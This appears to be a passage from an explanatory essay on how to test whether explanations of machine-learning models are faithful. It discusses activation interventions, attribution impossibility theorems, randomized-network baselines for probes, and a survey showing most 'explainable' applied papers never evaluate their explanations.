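Other benchmarks use a less reliable standard of truth. Some compare a heatmap with a box a person drew around the object. A faithful heatmap for B would fail this test because it highlights the tag, while an unfaithful one that highlights the lungs would pass.

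For models that are weighted sums, some benchmarks treat the weights as the correct explanation. Rawal and colleagues object that the usual measures of agreement with those weights overlook large errors. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, an explanation of 0.99 and 0.01 gets a perfect score because it has the right order and signs. The weights are also the same for every case, but the features that explain an output can vary.

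### Changing activations

An evaluator with access to a network's internals can change an activation and measure the effect on the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that such an effect can be a well-defined fact about the model. It is harder to establish that the model normally performs the relevant computation there. Disabling a component may change nothing because a backup takes over, and activating it may change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

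Suppose B also contains a unit that responds to pacemakers and adds 4 to the score, and that none of the 1,000 patients has a pacemaker. Forcing the unit on for a healthy patient without a tag raises the score from -1.5 to 2.5 and flips the answer. The unit can affect B's output, but it played no part in any of the 1,000 answers. An evaluator can reduce the risk of being misled by such a unit by setting it only to values it takes on real inputs, and by checking that switching it off also changes the output.

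Swapping activations between real inputs is a stricter test, but it can still mislead if the evaluator has too much freedom in matching activations to the steps of an algorithm. The paper cites a proof that existing methods of this type can produce explanations even for random networks.

### Predicting the model's answers

A good explanation should let someone predict what the model will do with inputs they haven't seen. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a statement in words that predicts the model's output, and treats a heatmap as only a measurement.

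Researchers used an earlier analysis to explain a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using microscope images of tissue, then tested that explanation. According to the explanation, disorganised tumours and tumours growing into fat raise the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They slid a small window across the tissue so that it gradually took in one of these features, and watched how the score changed. Every window contained real tissue, which avoids the problem of blank patches, but moving the window also drops some tissue from the other side.

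The score rose as fat cells among the tumour cells came into view, as the explanation predicted. But it also rose when healthy glands came into view and, in one place, when immune cells did. The researchers often found very high scores for healthy glands. Immune cells had low scores in many other places, so the explanation was unreliable about them but not always wrong.

A larger test used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to describe each image in words. Given the description and an explanation, GPT-4o then predicted whether the cancer model's score was high or low. The table gives the AUC of these predictions (guessing would give 0.5). The last two columns leave out images with scores near the middle, which should be harder to predict.

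| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 images | 81 clearer images | 29 clearest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| The full explanation | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The nonsense about camels and the reversed explanation are useful controls. If GPT-4o had been relying on its own medical knowledge, it should have done about equally well with every explanation. The results therefore suggest that it followed the explanation it received. But GPT-4o did hardly any better with the full explanation than with a single line about tumour and immune cells, so the test doesn't support the full explanation's extra details. Schirris and colleagues used a small sample of images, which they chose by hand. A low score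 could also mean that GPT-4o misread the tissue.

An explanation can also predict a model's answers correctly for the wrong reason. The claim that B answers "disease" when the lungs are cloudy predicts 96% of its answers in the original test. At a hospital without tags, the same claim would mispredict B's answer for every sick patient. Correct predictions therefore support an explanation more when they are made on new inputs for which rival explanations predict different answers.

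### A limit on attributions

Even a correctly computed attribution can be no better than random guessing for deciding how a model behaves near an input, whether it relies on a spurious feature, or what change would alter a decision. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Complete means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear means that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

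A case with one feature shows why. Take two models

$$f(x) = x \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method has to give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But a slight increase in the feature raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$. Someone who sees only the attribution and considers the two models equally likely can do no better than toss a coin.

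The theorem doesn't show that attributions fail on every network. If the evaluator knows that the model is a weighted sum, like B's score, a feature's attribution reveals its weight whenever the feature differs from its baseline. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and correctly gives 1 for $f$ and -1 for $g$.

The evaluator can also run the model again. At an input of 1.1, $f$ gives 1.1 and $g$ gives 0.88, which answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that once someone has stated exactly what they want to know about a model, running it repeatedly can answer that better than many complex attribution methods.

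### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found activity in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) describes similar results in AI. Attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. So have probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations.

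In their own demonstration, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations, but the probe's success has a different cause. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "awful". The probe is therefore using information that was already in the text rather than anything the network computed about sentiment.

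The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as the random seed or the sample of data.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the researchers measured something other than what they claim, for instance when they treat a successful probe as proof that the network computes the property.

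To make these precise, the researchers treat an explanation $e$ as a simple stand-in for the model and score it by

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[D\big(q(\text{model}),\; S_e(q)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a question, such as what the model would answer without the tag. The true result is $q(\text{model})$, $S_e(q)$ is the result the explanation implies, and $D$ measures the difference. Misspecification means that the lowest achievable $L$ is still high. For example, no weighted sum reproduces model C's yes-or-no answers. The best one gives 0.25 when neither feature is present, 0.75 when one is and 1.25 when both are, while C's answers are 0, 1 and 1, so the average squared error is 0.0625. Non-identifiability means that several explanations share the lowest $L$.

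### A test against random networks

The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised versions of the network. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_N$ measure the fit for $N$ randomised ones, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \text{ that are at least } T}{N + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

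The researchers applied the test to three probes, each with 100 random networks. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random networks. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. Before the network processed them, the initial representations of the words explained about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through layers with random weights, they explained about 38%. The trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random layers, so the trained layers had contributed to the result.

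A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but not detectably more of it than a random network would pass on. A layer that passes has gained something from training, but this doesn't show that the model uses it or that the explanation is the only one that fits. The paper's claim that comparison with fully randomised networks leaves no "dead salmon" (false positives) is too strong, because with a threshold of 0.05 the test can still accept up to one random network in 20.

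Besides comparing the model with a version that has random weights, researchers can randomise a single block of the network, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version. The paper recommends that they report which comparison they used, how uncertain the result is, how poorly the best explanation fits, and which rival explanations have not been ruled out. Many of these checks take little compute because they don't require retraining.

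The paper disputes the objection that better explanation methods will solve the problem without these statistics, since many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. It also acknowledges that researchers could choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, and proposes making them state the choice so that readers can judge it.

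### What should count as evidence?

Lee and colleagues think that explanations can serve as evaluations if the claims people base on them are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that some test could prove wrong. A reproducible claim holds up across repeated runs and unfamiliar data, and a predictive one says what will happen in conditions nobody has tried. They rate four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models, which first estimate concepts chosen by people and then base the answer on those:

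| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three requirements. To show why the requirements matter, Lee and colleagues return to the example of translating "doctor" into Spanish. Suppose every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the training text perfectly. Sentences about female doctors or male teachers would show which is right, because the neuron's activations would differ under the two explanations.

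They also discuss models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In popular datasets for this task, a model could often get the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. But a later study found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use this shortcut. Lee and colleagues hope that explanations can show whether a particular model uses it.

The table is the weak point because it rates whole families of methods, while a test can refute only particular claims. The claim "B's answer depends on the tag" is falsifiable whether it came from a heatmap, a probe or a guess. Probes also get the only "yes" for reproducibility, but they work on random networks too, so a result can be reproducible and still reveal nothing that the network has learned. Lee and colleagues accept that falsifiable and reproducible claims may not be enough, so they also require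 predictions.

Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the model. For them, a claim about how B handles tags is good enough if it lets a developer remove the tags' influence and predict the mistakes that remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares this view but points out that usefulness must be tested against a control. If changing a supposedly meaningful feature improves a model, the evaluator should check whether changing a random one improves it just as much. An explanation may also be useful only in some situations. The claim about cloudy lungs would work fairly well at the first hospital and fail at the next, so a pragmatist has to say which situations the explanation must cover.

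### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should avoid the problem by using models they can read directly. Unless an explanation is equivalent to the black box, it will be wrong about the model in some cases. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, particularly on tables of meaningful data. For example, a few rules about age and past offences can predict reoffending about as well as the COMPAS system.

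The pneumonia project of the 1990s supports her, because a readable model revealed the dangerous rule about asthma. Her argument about black boxes is less convincing as a case against using explanations to diagnose a model's faults, because an evaluator who shows that erasing a tag flips B's answers has good evidence of a shortcut, even without describing everything else B does.

Readable models are also hard to build for images and language, where the inputs are pixels and words instead of meaningful columns. Concept bottleneck models are a compromise. Given a knee X-ray, one might first estimate features like bone spurs and then use them to grade the arthritis. Lee and colleagues report that performance on this task improved significantly when experts could correct the model's intermediate predictions. But experts have to choose and label the concepts, which often don't carry over to other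 tasks. The step from pixels to concepts is still a black box, and the model could infer bone spurs from a hospital tag.

Size also limits how well people can understand a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so someone who could read each rule in a model with thousands of simple rules might still not understand the whole model. An evaluator assessing somebody else's neural network also can't choose a different kind of model.

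### How often do people check?

*What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied AI to a practical problem and called the model explainable. Of these, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanations.

Papers that used existing methods evaluated them less often. Of the 49 papers that proposed a new method, 16 (33%) evaluated it. Of the other 138, which used SHAP, LIME or a combination of methods, only 19 (14%) did. Of the 102 that used SHAP alone, 10 (10%) did.

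The sample is limited to open-access papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, and only one person did the manual review. But Mainali and Weber counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the explanations as an evaluation, even a case study, so the share of papers that tested faithfulness was probably below 19%.
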